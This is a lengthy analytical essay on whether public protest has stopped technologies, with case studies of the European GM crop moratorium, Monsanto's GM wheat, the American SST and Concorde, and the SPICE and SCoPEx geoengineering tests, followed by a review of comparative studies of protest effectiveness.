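Concentration among food retailers explains how quickly British shops changed, but not why they turned against GM food. In the summer of 1996, Zeneca's tomato paste outsold every competitor in Britain, even though its cans openly described the tomatoes as "genetically altered." The powerful chains that later removed GM food from their shelves could just as well have made it ordinary if their customers had kept buying it.

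Another difficulty is that national bans began in 1997, before any supermarket had withdrawn GM ingredients, so the supermarkets cannot have caused them. Bans and blocked approvals kept GM seeds out of the fields. But the bans covered particular crops and did not require shops to remove soya ingredients that were legal throughout the EU. The supermarkets removed those on their own.

The American movement had some effect. Fast-food and catering chains worried about campaigns against their french fries, and farmers stopped growing Monsanto's GM potato. In 1999 Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz switched away from GM ingredients. All these food companies sold under well-known names to customers who might refuse their products. GM soya, maize and cotton mostly became oil, syrup, animal feed or cloth, so shoppers did not see them. By 2006 GM varieties covered almost 90% of the American area planted with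 soya, 60% of the area planted with maize and 83% of the area planted with cotton.

### Regulation, food scares and national vetoes

The evidence only partly supports another common explanation, that Europeans regulate more cautiously than Americans. The 1990 rules fit it, since they treated genetic engineering itself as a reason for special scrutiny. But from the 1960s to the mid-1980s the United States was stricter than Europe on many hazards, and a 2013 study that averaged across technologies found no significant difference overall. European caution over GM crops was also recent. Before 1998 the EU had approved nine applications under the same 1990 rules that were later used to hold up the others, so the rules made a halt possible but did not cause it on their own.

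Mad cow disease had damaged trust in officials who said that food was safe. A woman in north London said in 1996, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." This distrust probably made the later campaign more believable, but it can't have been enough alone, because Zeneca's paste sold well in the months after the British announcement. Opposition in Britain also rose less than in Greece, from 33% to just over half, although Britain had most of the sick cattle.

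The best explanation for the halt in approvals is that a handful of member states could block a seed for the entire EU, so public hostility did not need to spread to every country. In the four blocking countries in the table, opposition rose by between 8 and 30 points and reached at least 65%. In Austria and Sweden, opposition was already high and hardly changed, and their governments did not join the block, though Austria had its own bans. Four cases are a small sample, but they suggest that ministers responded more to a sudden rise in opposition than to long-standing opposition. American opponents had no equivalent veto, because federal agencies approved crops for the whole country.

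Hostility also affected companies' investment. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German pharmaceutical firms and the earlier movement against genetic engineering, found that protest weakened the managers who championed the technology and divided the firms' leaders. Some firms shifted investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany.

### Harrison's case study

In 2023 Harrison also wrote a longer study of the European campaign, to see whether protest might bring about a pause in AI development. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and about ten more on research into social movements. He also surveyed six historians who know the GM history, which is enough to show whether specialists find an account plausible but too few to show how widely they agree with it. In a separate survey of 120 experts on protest that he drew on, 64% thought public opinion at least "quite important"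 to whether a movement influences policymakers, and 67% thought the same of a sympathetic government.

In his account, unrelated trigger events and hostile media coverage turned the public in 1996–1997, national governments changed course between 1997 and 1999, and EU-wide rules tightened from 1999. He gives most weight to the protesters' allies in governing parties, especially the Greens, and to each country's freedom to set its own policy. Because strict countries would not loosen their rules, companies that wanted a single European market had to accept stricter common ones. He thinks the supermarket campaigns helped but mostly reinforced a change already under way, a smaller role than Schurman and Munro give them.

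The campaign managed this with few street protesters, and Harrison found no GM protests in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of participants. Activists instead occupied Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes, undressed at the World Food Summit and destroyed test fields, often secretly. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Sabotage made trials more expensive, but companies also had little reason to test seeds they could not sell.

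The industry had far more money. Sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign. Harrison cites research on lobbying in which companies and citizens' groups each succeeded about 60% of the time in Europe. In the United States, companies succeeded 89% of the time and citizens' groups 40%.

Harrison's estimate that protest made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely is hard to check. If the chance with protest was 80%, his estimate implies a chance of 30% to 50% without it. Mad cow disease alone might have made ministers cautious enough for the chance to be that high. But the objections that held up the approval process came partly from material that campaigners had supplied, and France seems unlikely to have reversed itself within two years without a public quarrel. An increase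 of 30 to 40 points seems a safe estimate.

Harrison is more confident about the history than about the lessons he draws from it. GM crops had little military or geopolitical importance, and European governments could restrict them without a worldwide treaty. Shoppers could also easily refuse the first GM foods, because these saved farmers some money but were not noticeably cheaper or better.

### The wheat that farmers refused

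In 1997 Monsanto began field tests of a wheat that tolerates Roundup. American farmers had quickly adopted its soybeans with the same trait. Yet on 10 May 2004 the company announced it would stop developing the wheat, and the following month it withdrew its applications to regulators, according to U.S. Wheat Associates' *Monsanto Withdraws Roundup Ready Wheat Regulatory Submissions* (2004). Formally, Monsanto only deferred the wheat, promising to keep watching for a better time.

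The opposition that mattered came from farmers. Wheat exports, about half the American crop, were worth some $5 billion a year, and buyers in Europe and Japan said they would not take GM wheat because their customers did not want it. Canada's national wheat board reported that 87% of its buyers required proof that wheat was not genetically modified, according to the Greenpeace article *Monsanto throws another GM crop on the scrapheap*. Farmers had also seen European customers reject GM maize and soya (Times Higher Education, 2004).

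Monsanto said the new wheat could raise yields by 5% to 15%. Suppose that a farmer harvests 10% more. Leaving aside the costs of seed and weedkiller, a fall of about 9% in the price cancels the gain:

1.10 × 0.91 ≈ 1.00

A refusal by major foreign buyers could easily have pushed the price down by more than that. Because grain from many farms mixes in the same elevators and ships, farmers who planted ordinary wheat would have received the same lower price and gained nothing. Monsanto had modified only spring wheat, which grows mainly in the northern plains. Alan Tracy, president of U.S. Wheat Associates, which promotes American wheat abroad, told a newspaper that few producers stood to benefit but "the market impact was something of concern to all U.S. producers" (reposted on CropChoice).

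Monsanto had other reasons to give up its GM wheat. *Monsanto's GM wheat programme ceases* (Phillips, 2004) quotes a company spokesman who mentioned the shrinking area of spring wheat along with dissent among growers and buyers. Some farmers said that weeds were not much of a problem in wheat. The project was also small, with a 2003–04 budget of about $5 million, less than 1% of Monsanto's research spending, according to Down To Earth's *Rounded up*. The Mail & Guardian reported that the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the wheat, which seems too high, since seven years at $5 million a year comes to $35 million.

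Monsanto lost little by withdrawing its genetically modified wheat, and it might eventually have dropped the crop without any protest. But only months earlier it had been pressing growers to endorse the wheat, which suggests that it still wanted to go ahead. American consumer groups claimed the victory, though on their own they had done little to slow the spread of modified soybeans or maize. European shoppers had more influence than American campaigners on what North Dakota farmers planted, because the Europeans were the farmers' customers.

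### After the moratorium

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the moratorium to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, but the European side denied that one existed. In September 2006, a WTO panel found that there had been a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and that it had caused "undue delay," according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative. The panel also ruled against the national bans because they lacked adequate risk assessments.

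The ruling did not make Europe grow GM crops. Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, written from a critical viewpoint, pointed out that the panel had faulted the delay but left countries free to have strict laws or reject an application. By then the EU had such laws. It had resumed approvals in 2004 after adopting the stricter rules that, according to Howse and Horn (2009) in *European Communities*, the governments had been waiting for. Yet companies won approval to plant only one more GM crop, a starch potato called Amflora, in 2010. Its maker withdrew it from the market, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013.

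The halt was much less complete for imports. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed its animals. Food made directly from GM crops needs a label, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate them do not. Supermarkets therefore have little reason to fear a backlash over the feed, and livestock farmers would find it expensive to replace. European opponents stopped the planting of GM crops and got GM ingredients out of most food, but Europe still depends on GM crops for animal feed.

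Opponents' success in Europe also influenced other countries. Poor countries that exported food to Europe worried that they would be unable to sell their harvests if they grew genetically modified crops, and some governments took Europe's caution as a sign that the crops were dangerous.

### Gene-edited plants

Since about 2012, breeders have had tools such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's own genes at a chosen place without necessarily adding genes from another species. The European Commission proposed separate rules for such plants in July 2023. Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the result the most radical change to Europe's GM rules in three decades.

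Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that the regulation divides plants by how they have been changed. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced, and once regulators confirm this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Category 2 plants have larger or more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment and an authorization, and any member state can ban their cultivation. For category 1, the EU has largely given up the principle behind its 1990 rules that using genetic engineering is itself a reason for scrutiny.

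Farmers had been part of the coalition against GM crops in the 1990s. In 2026, however, Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farm organizations and cooperatives, called the new rules a "landmark decision," according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. A group of 30 organizations from across the food industry also welcomed the rules. Opponents said in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

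Public worry seems to have faded as well. In 2010, 66% of Europeans told Eurobarometer that they were very or fairly worried about GM organisms in food. In 2019, 27% of those who had heard of at least one food-safety topic listed GM ingredients among their main concerns. These figures can't show how much worry fell, because the 2019 question asked people to pick the topics that concerned them most, and someone worried about GM food might have been more worried about pesticides.

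The reform did not help the older GM crops. At Parliament's request, the regulation bars plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide from category 1, even if breeders edit them with the newest tools. Companies brought these two traits to Europe in the 1990s. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also lists the exclusion of edited plants from organic farming and the lack of a similar path for farm animals among the reform's limits. The rules came into force on 16 July 2026 but do not apply until 17 July 2028, almost thirty years after the EU's last approval before the moratorium.

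## Supersonic airliners and geoengineering experiments

The companies that developed GM crops paid for the work themselves and could sell their seeds elsewhere when Europe refused them. The American supersonic airliner depended on money that Congress had to approve every year. Opponents can stop such a project by getting one body to refuse funding or permission, without having to change a whole market.

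### The American supersonic transport

In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound. No manufacturer would risk the full cost, so the government agreed to pay 75% of the development costs, and later 90%. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back for fast flight. According to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State, the swinging wing proved too heavy and complex, and Boeing replaced it with a fixed one as costs kept rising.

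An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people along its whole route hear as a crack like thunder, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested whether people would get used to sonic booms by having military jets produce 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. The FAA received more than 15,000 complaints, and by the end 27% of residents said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day. Most said they could, but a government cannot easily impose a nuisance that a quarter of a city finds intolerable.

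In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. It had a few thousand members, placed newspaper advertisements and published a handbook on the SST. By 1970 the government was promising to ban supersonic flight over land. The ban would meet the League's main demand, but it would also rule out routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which weakened the commercial case for the plane.

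Scientists gave Congress other reasons to object. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a review of the SST for the Nixon White House, testified in 1970 that it would make as much noise on takeoff as fifty jumbo jets. In March 1971 the atmospheric physicist James McDonald testified that water vapor from the plane's exhaust could thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Senator William Proxmire repeated the cancer warning the night before the House voted, according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*.

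Proxmire was mainly an opponent of wasteful spending, and Time's *How the SST Died* reported that he had led the fight against the plane for ten years. In 1970 environmental groups formed the Coalition Against the SST and worked with him. Economists who disagreed as widely as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith also opposed the subsidy. A member of Congress who did not care about the ozone layer could vote against the SST to save money.

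| Date | Chamber | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Senate | 52–41 | Cut all funds; a compromise with the House paid for work until the end of March |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 215–204 | Refused further money |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 51–46 | Refused to restore the money |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 58–37 | Removed $85.3 million for continued development, ending an attempt to revive the plane |

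The March votes were close. If six representatives or three senators had changed sides, their chamber would have voted to keep funding the plane. President Nixon telephoned undecided members and told Senator Margaret Chase Smith that he would keep a naval shipyard near her state's border open. She still voted no, as did 17 Republican senators.

Opponents of the neutron bomb had needed both chambers to block production, but opponents of the SST needed only one, because a project that relies on yearly appropriations stops when either chamber refuses to fund it. In May the House voted to revive the plane, and the Senate alone stopped it. A change in House procedure probably also helped opponents. Before 1971, members could vote on amendments without having their names recorded. The House vote on the SST in March was one of the first under new rules that let voters see how their representatives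 had voted.

A newspaper report from the time, held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, credited both environmentalists and people who wanted the government to spend its money on other things with the SST's defeat. The timing suggests that the environmentalists made the difference. Boeing's design had failed and costs had risen by the end of the 1960s, but Congress kept funding the SST until it became a national environmental issue in 1970. That year, Nixon's *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* repeated a pledge not to begin production until all environmental concerns were satisfied. But the margins were so small that environmentalists would probably have lost without the votes of people who objected to the cost.

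The campaign had less influence on whether Americans would ever have flown in Boeing's plane. The government had spent nearly a billion dollars on an aircraft that had never flown, and airlines would still have had to buy an expensive plane that could use its speed only over water. Britain and France built such a plane, and it sold very badly.

### Concorde

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in a treaty of November 1962, which had no withdrawal clause. When Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in 1964, it wanted to cancel the plane because of the cost, but it stayed in after its lawyers warned that France could take Britain to the International Court of Justice and win heavy damages. Estimated development costs rose from about £150 million to more than £1 billion. Concorde had critics, including the Anti-Concorde Project in Britain, but they could not stop it by persuading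 one parliament to withhold funding, because a government that broke the treaty risked having to pay the other.

Concorde entered service in January 1976. The following month the American transportation secretary, William Coleman, allowed a sixteen-month trial of flights to Washington and New York. The Washington flights began in May. In New York, residents near Kennedy airport feared the noise, and the Port Authority, which ran the airport, refused to let the plane land. British Airways and Air France sued. Protesters drove slowly around the airport to block its roads, but in 1977 federal courts ruled that the Port Authority could not keep delaying a decision about noise. In October the Supreme Court declined to extend the ban, and the New York flights began on 22 November, eighteen months after those to Washington.

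The New York dispute came too late to explain Concorde's commercial failure. Airlines had held options on more than 70 planes, but Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973 and others followed. Only 14 Concordes entered regular service, all with the British and French national airlines, which flew them until 2003. The plane carried about 100 people, used several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and could cross the Atlantic but not the Pacific without stopping.

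### The American ban on supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the FAA barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) says that "significant public backlash" to the boom tests of the 1960s and 1970s led to the ban. In 1973 the agency gave the more technical reason that nobody could identify a level of boom the public would accept. The two explanations are consistent, since so many people objected to the booms that the tests failed to find such a level.

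Other countries had similar rules, and together with the ban they left Concorde with few routes besides the North Atlantic. From 1979 to 1980, Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas, but just below the speed of sound, so passengers saved almost no time. The ban was only part of the reason Concorde sold poorly. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options before it took effect, though airlines had known since 1970 that it was likely. The fuel prices of late 1973 would also have hurt sales without the ban.

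In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. In February that year the company Boom Supersonic had flown a test aircraft faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. The technique, Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground (about 340 meters per second) than in the cold air at cruising height (about 295). This difference bends the shock waves back upward if the plane is not too fast. In still air the limit is roughly:

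340 / 295 ≈ Mach 1.15

An ordinary airliner cruises at about Mach 0.85, so the technique would shorten the cruise by about a quarter. Concorde flew at Mach 2.

In June 2026 the FAA proposed to replace the speed limit with a noise limit. Planes could fly faster than sound if the pressure from their booms did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, about a twentieth of the pressure from a Concorde boom. The limit would exclude even the softer booms that NASA is studying with its X-59 aircraft. The rule was still pending in late August, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the FAA has until June 2027 to set final noise standards. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) adds that sponsors of a similar bill in Congress may press for a vote before the session ends.

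Under the proposal, people on the ground should still hear no booms, which is most of what the Oklahoma City complainants wanted. But different people are now shaping it. In August 2025 the FAA held eight listening sessions on the subject with manufacturers and trade associations. Few Americans today have heard a sonic boom from an airliner, so few have a reason to complain.

### SPICE

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. Its best-known form, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British university project that set out in 2010 to study how to do this. Most of its £1.6 million in funding came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body.

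The team planned to pump 150 liters of water, about two baths, up a hose to a balloon one kilometer above a field. The water would not have affected the climate, but EPSRC still required the team to pass a review, called a "stage-gate", before the test. According to a summary by Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, an independent panel judged the plans by five criteria, including whether the team had ways to learn what the public thought.

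EPSRC postponed the SPICE test on 26 September 2011. The best-known open letter against it, ETC Group's *Open letter about SPICE geoengineering test* (2011), is dated 25 September, though Harrison places it later on the day of the postponement. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* also reported that the delay came after 60 organizations had signed ETC Group's petition. This order would suggest that the campaigners influenced the decision. But Matthew Watson, the lead scientist, wrote on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), that he worried people would think the team had ignored signs from the panel and gone ahead with its press briefing. So the panel seems to have had doubts before most of the public had heard of the test.

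The campaigners also failed to persuade the government. According to the blog Geoengineering Politics (2011), the Department of Energy and Climate Change rejected all their arguments and left the decision to the research councils.

The team cancelled the test in May 2012. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Watson gave three reasons. First, no international rules existed for such research, and he personally found the test "somewhat premature". Second, someone had applied for a patent on the delivery method before the project began, but most of the team learned the details only a year into it. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* reports that the application named two members of the team and that the funders knew about it before they awarded the grant. Third, Watson said that resolving these questions would take so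 long that further postponement amounted to cancellation, because the results would be less useful near the end of the project.

Watson called the patent a decisive factor, according to Nature's *A charter for geoengineering*. Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer working on the balloon, instead stressed that EPSRC, the funder, had never given its approval, and said "we've decided we've had enough of waiting." Delay adds to the interest a nuclear plant's owner pays, whereas a research team can lose its funding when its grant runs out. The two accounts are compatible, because the patent dispute might have come too late to matter if EPSRC had let the team fly in October 2011, as planned.

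The evidence supports Harrison's view that the protest had little influence, although EPSRC probably created the stage-gate because it expected geoengineering to be controversial. Commercial motives were also a sensitive subject in this field. Hunt said that patents were normal in engineering and that he had not at first understood how much climate scientists distrusted them.

### SCoPEx

Harvard's SCoPEx (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment) would have released up to about two kilograms of particles from a high balloon and measured how they behaved. The team first planned a flight to test the equipment, without particles, from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation was to launch the balloon, on the condition that Harvard's outside advisory committee recommended the flight.

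On 21 February 2021 the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups asked for the flight to be cancelled. They wrote that the technology carried "risks of catastrophic consequences" and that nobody had consulted the Saami. Kahn and Levien (2021), in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*, report that the council's vice president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, accepted that the flight itself posed limited risks, but her organization objected to developing the technology at all. It had also refused an invitation to meet the researchers, because a meeting would look like a negotiation over how to go ahead.

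On 31 March the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, saying the scientific community was "divided regarding geoengineering," according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). The advisory committee recommended consulting people in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there. David Keith, one of the project's leaders, objected that most climate scientists and three of the biggest American environmental groups did not share the Saami Council's view.

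Public pressure very probably stopped this flight. The equipment, contractor and date were in place, the risk was small, and the refusal came five weeks after the letter. The committee might have asked for consultation anyway, but it had not done so before the letter. SCoPEx kept its donors, who included Bill Gates, but it depended on a launch company owned by the Swedish state, which had to answer to Swedish citizens.

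It is harder to say why the experiment never took place anywhere else. Keith said in 2021 that the team was considering a move to the United States. The Indigenous Environmental Network, which campaigned against the experiment, claims in *Indigenous Peoples Celebrate End of Harvard's Geoengineering Experiment SCoPEx* that Indigenous opposition had already stopped an earlier plan near Tucson, Arizona. Shaw and Stock report in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the team suspended work in August 2023 and that Frank Keutsch, the principal investigator, gave up the experiment in March 2024. Keutsch told reporters that it was time to pursue other research, and Keith had left Harvard for the University of Chicago in 2023. But The Verge reports that one of the leaders told Nature the project had struggled with media attention and with the committee's calls for formal public engagement. The 2021 protest therefore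 contributed to the end of SCoPEx, though less clearly than to the loss of the Swedish flight.

### Outdoor tests since then

Harrison describes the result as a de facto moratorium on stratospheric experiments by universities. It did not stop people who needed nobody's consent. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying less than 10 grams of sulfur each in Mexico, and the Mexican government announced a ban in January 2023. An independent researcher in Britain made two secret flights in 2021 and 2022 with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Neither effort produced much useful science. In *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024), Gernot Wagner, a former director of Harvard's geoengineering program, said that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave room for "irresponsible actors."

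Researchers who worked in public still met resistance. In April 2024 a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. City officials, who said they had not known about the test, stopped it within weeks, and the city council voted in June not to let it resume.

In Britain, by contrast, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds risky research, announced a program of about £57 million in May 2025. The program included plans for several small outdoor tests, and the agency required the teams to assess the environmental effects and consult local people before starting them.

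## Studies that compare many protests at once

Historians write about the neutron bomb and SCoPEx because protest seemed to make a difference. They rarely write about petitions that planning offices ignored. Because of this selection bias, someone who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how often opposition works.

Suppose 1,000 projects meet organized opposition and 100 of them stop. Historians and journalists write about 80 of those 100, but only 90 of the 900 that go ahead. Someone who read all their work would count 80 stopped projects out of 170, a success rate of 47%, when the real rate is 10%. Even the real rate does not measure the opposition's influence, because sponsors may have abandoned some of those projects anyway. If they abandon 8% of similar projects that nobody opposes, the opposition has raised the rate by only 2 percentage points.

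A larger collection of protests helps only with the first problem. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) maps 649 energy projects that met local resistance and reports that more than a quarter were cancelled, suspended or delayed. The map includes many failed protests, though it probably misses small disputes that attracted little attention. It also leaves out projects that nobody opposed, some of which run late or collapse too. Pi and colleagues' 43 AI disputes and the counts of blocked data centers also leave out unopposed projects.

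### Places where protest might have happened

The sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to avoid selection bias by choosing places that faced a threat, whether or not anyone had protested. In *Comparing Communities “At Risk” for Mobilization* (2012), a chapter of their book, they point out that their field relies heavily on studies of single movements, and that such studies cannot show how typical a movement is.

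McAdam's *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* describes a study of 20 American communities where companies proposed large energy projects between 2000 and 2005, including terminals for liquefied natural gas. Each project needed a formal federal review because the Environmental Protection Agency considered it a significant environmental risk. The communities held 28 protests in all, 24 of them in a single community. The protests led to no arrests, injuries or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

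*To Act or Not to Act*, an article on 20 communities facing the same kind of proposal, counts 10 opposition movements. McAdam counts only one real movement among the 20, probably because the article uses a looser definition. Twenty communities are also too few to give a precise rate. If they were a random sample, one movement in 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. *Site Fights* (McAdam, Boudet and colleagues, 2010) compared 11 oil and gas pipeline projects in 16 developing countries and noted that large projects often, but not always, provoke intense opposition.

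McAdam argues that a real threat starts a movement only if people see it as a threat and have a group through which to act. He cites an experiment by William Gamson and two colleagues, who paid 33 groups of people to discuss a gas station owner whom an oil company wanted to remove. The person running each session pressed the group harder and harder to support the company. Just under half of the groups resisted, although the unfairness was obvious. McAdam thinks it is much easier to use an existing organization than to build a new one. The Dutch campaign against the neutron bomb fits this view, since a political party and the churches backed it from early on.

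*Does Opposition Matter?* (McAdam and Boudet, 2012) compared the level of opposition to each project with the project's outcome. McAdam and Boudet expected to find little effect because there had been so little protest, but the link was surprisingly strong. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions associated with an outcome. A lack of community mobilization was enough on its own to explain why regulators approved a project. If this rule had no exceptions, every rejected project had faced some opposition. Opposition led to rejection only in combination with other conditions.

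Opposition was most weakly linked to whether a company finally built the project. That depended mostly on the energy market, as it did at Wyhl.

The link between opposition and rejection may not be entirely causal. A badly chosen site can prompt residents to organize, but regulators might have reason to reject it even if nobody protested. The small sample is also a problem for this method, because five yes-or-no conditions make 32 possible combinations, and most of them would have at most one community.

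### Twenty years of protest in three countries

Marco Giugni compared changes over time, following the environmental, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. He counted protests reported in one major newspaper per country, using the Monday issues and, for the *New York Times*, the Sunday ones too, according to the University of Geneva's *Social Protest and Policy Change* project page.

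In the American part of *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) measured policy mainly by government spending. For the environmental movement, he used the Environmental Protection Agency's share of the federal budget and the states' spending on environmental protection, and for the peace movement, he used the defense share of the federal budget. For the antinuclear movement, he used nuclear power's share of electricity production and the number of construction permits. He then tested whether policy changed in the year after a rise in protest, and whether it changed more when politicians or the public also supported the movement.

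Giugni and Yamasaki summarize the results for all three countries. Each test in this table covers one movement in one country:

| How protest might change policy | Tests | Effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Protest alone | 9 | 2 |
| Protest wins over politicians, who then change policy | 3 | 0 |
| Protest changes public opinion, which then changes policy | 6 | 0 |
| Protest together with political allies | 9 | 3 |
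| Protest together with favorable public opinion | 6 | 2 |
| Protest together with both | 6 | 3 |

Giugni concludes that protest has little effect by itself and a moderate one when allies and public opinion are both favorable. The peace movement had no effect in any of the tests, which he attributes to the difficulty of changing defense and foreign policy.

The evidence for a joint effect is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Protest with allies did better than protest alone in only one more test out of nine. In the American analysis, environmental protest had almost no relationship with the Environmental Protection Agency's budget share (a coefficient of 0.02, where 0 means no relationship). Supportive statements by politicians had a coefficient of 0.37, though with only about 20 yearly observations this could have been chance. When Giugni multiplied protest by the statements, the coefficient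 was 0.48, but he did not include protest and statements separately in the same calculation, so much of the apparent joint effect could come from the politicians' statements. He acknowledges that this omission makes the result hard to interpret. He also had too few observations to add control variables.

Protest can also be a reaction to policy. American defense spending grew faster after years with more peace protests, most likely because Reagan's military buildup had provoked them. A correlation like this can make an effective movement look useless. Conversely, a review of Giugni's 2004 book, *Social Protest and Policy Change*, points out that whatever provokes a movement also shifts public opinion and puts pressure on institutions, so protest can get credit for changes that would have come anyway.

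Budgets are also a poor guide to what happens to a particular technology. The deferral of the neutron bomb was a major success for its opponents, but it would hardly have shown up in the defense budget. Since American utilities ordered no reactors for decades after 1978, protesters had few construction permits left to prevent. The weak direct effects Giugni found are therefore better evidence about national spending than about whether opponents can stop a single weapon or power plant.

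### Thirty periods of strong and weak protest

Giugni and Yamasaki later reanalyzed the data by the same method as McAdam and Boudet. They picked 30 periods in which a movement was either unusually active or unusually quiet, and recorded whether policy had clearly changed two years later, or five years later for nuclear power. Counting their cases gives this result:

| Movement | Policy changed after strong protest | Policy changed after weak protest |
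|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Antinuclear | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Peace | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| All | 5 of 14 | 6 of 16 |

Overall, policy changed about as often after quiet periods as after active ones, but the two movements differed greatly. The environmental movement did better when it was active, while the peace movement did worse. The peace result is probably due to timing, since governments can cut defense spending most easily when the world is calm and few people feel a need to march.

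The reanalysis gives mixed support to the idea that movements need allies. Protest was never enough by itself, as Giugni had argued. But environmental policy changed when protest was strong and the movement's allies held relatively few seats, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The fit was best in the United States and poorest in Italy under Giugni's original method, but best in Italy under the new one. Part of this change may come from Italian opinion data that he did not have the first time.

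The two antinuclear successes came about in different ways. In 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, Italy had strong protests and a hostile public, but the movement had few allies in parliament. Most major parties then turned against nuclear power, and a referendum in 1987 led to a moratorium. Switzerland had little protest in 1988 and 1989, but 57% of the public opposed nuclear power and the left held about a quarter of the seats in parliament. In 1990 Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium. The method counts this as a change without protest, although the Swiss movement had been fighting a planned plant at Kaiseraugst since 1975, and that campaign probably helped put the question on the ballot. A study that looks only two or five years ahead will miss such slow effects, which also contributed to the German phase-out.

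### The costs of holding out and giving in

These studies measure the protesters and the politics around them more closely than the people who have to decide. Luders (2012), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on the American civil rights movement, argues that the outcome depends on two possible losses to the target, the company or government that the protesters want to influence. The disruption cost is what the target loses if it holds out, such as sales or votes. The concession cost is what it loses if it gives in.

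A target that faces a high disruption cost and a low concession cost will usually give in. British supermarkets were in this position over GM ingredients, because their customers were angry and other suppliers were available. If the disruption cost is low and the concession cost is high, the target will resist. *The Calculus of Compromise* (Luders, 2012) found this among some interests in the segregated South. When both costs are high, the target wavers, as the Dutch cabinet did for six years over cruise missiles. When both are low, it tends to do what others are doing.

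Suppose a boycott would cost each of two companies $30 million, while dropping the product would cost the first $25 million and the second $200 million. The boycott should stop the first company but not the second, even if the protesters are equally determined. For the second to give in, something else, such as a hostile minister or a cheap substitute, would have to raise the cost of holding out or lower the cost of giving in. This would explain why protest often seems to work only alongside other conditions.

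Turner and De Fazio apply the argument to the civil rights movement in Northern Ireland and stress that third parties, such as the media and countermovements, also affect how a target sees its costs. Foreign buyers had this effect in the dispute over Monsanto's wheat.

The weakness of Luders's argument is that a historian who knows the outcome can easily find costs that explain it. If a company gives in, the historian can always conclude that the protest must have hurt it. The argument can be properly tested only by estimating both costs from documents written before the decision, or from comparable companies that faced no protest.

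### Harrison's estimates

Harrison's estimates, each a judgment after a few hours' reading, cover a wider range of technologies than Giugni's study. In percentage points, they are:

| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| End of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| European moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
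| End of SPICE | 10–30 |
| German nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

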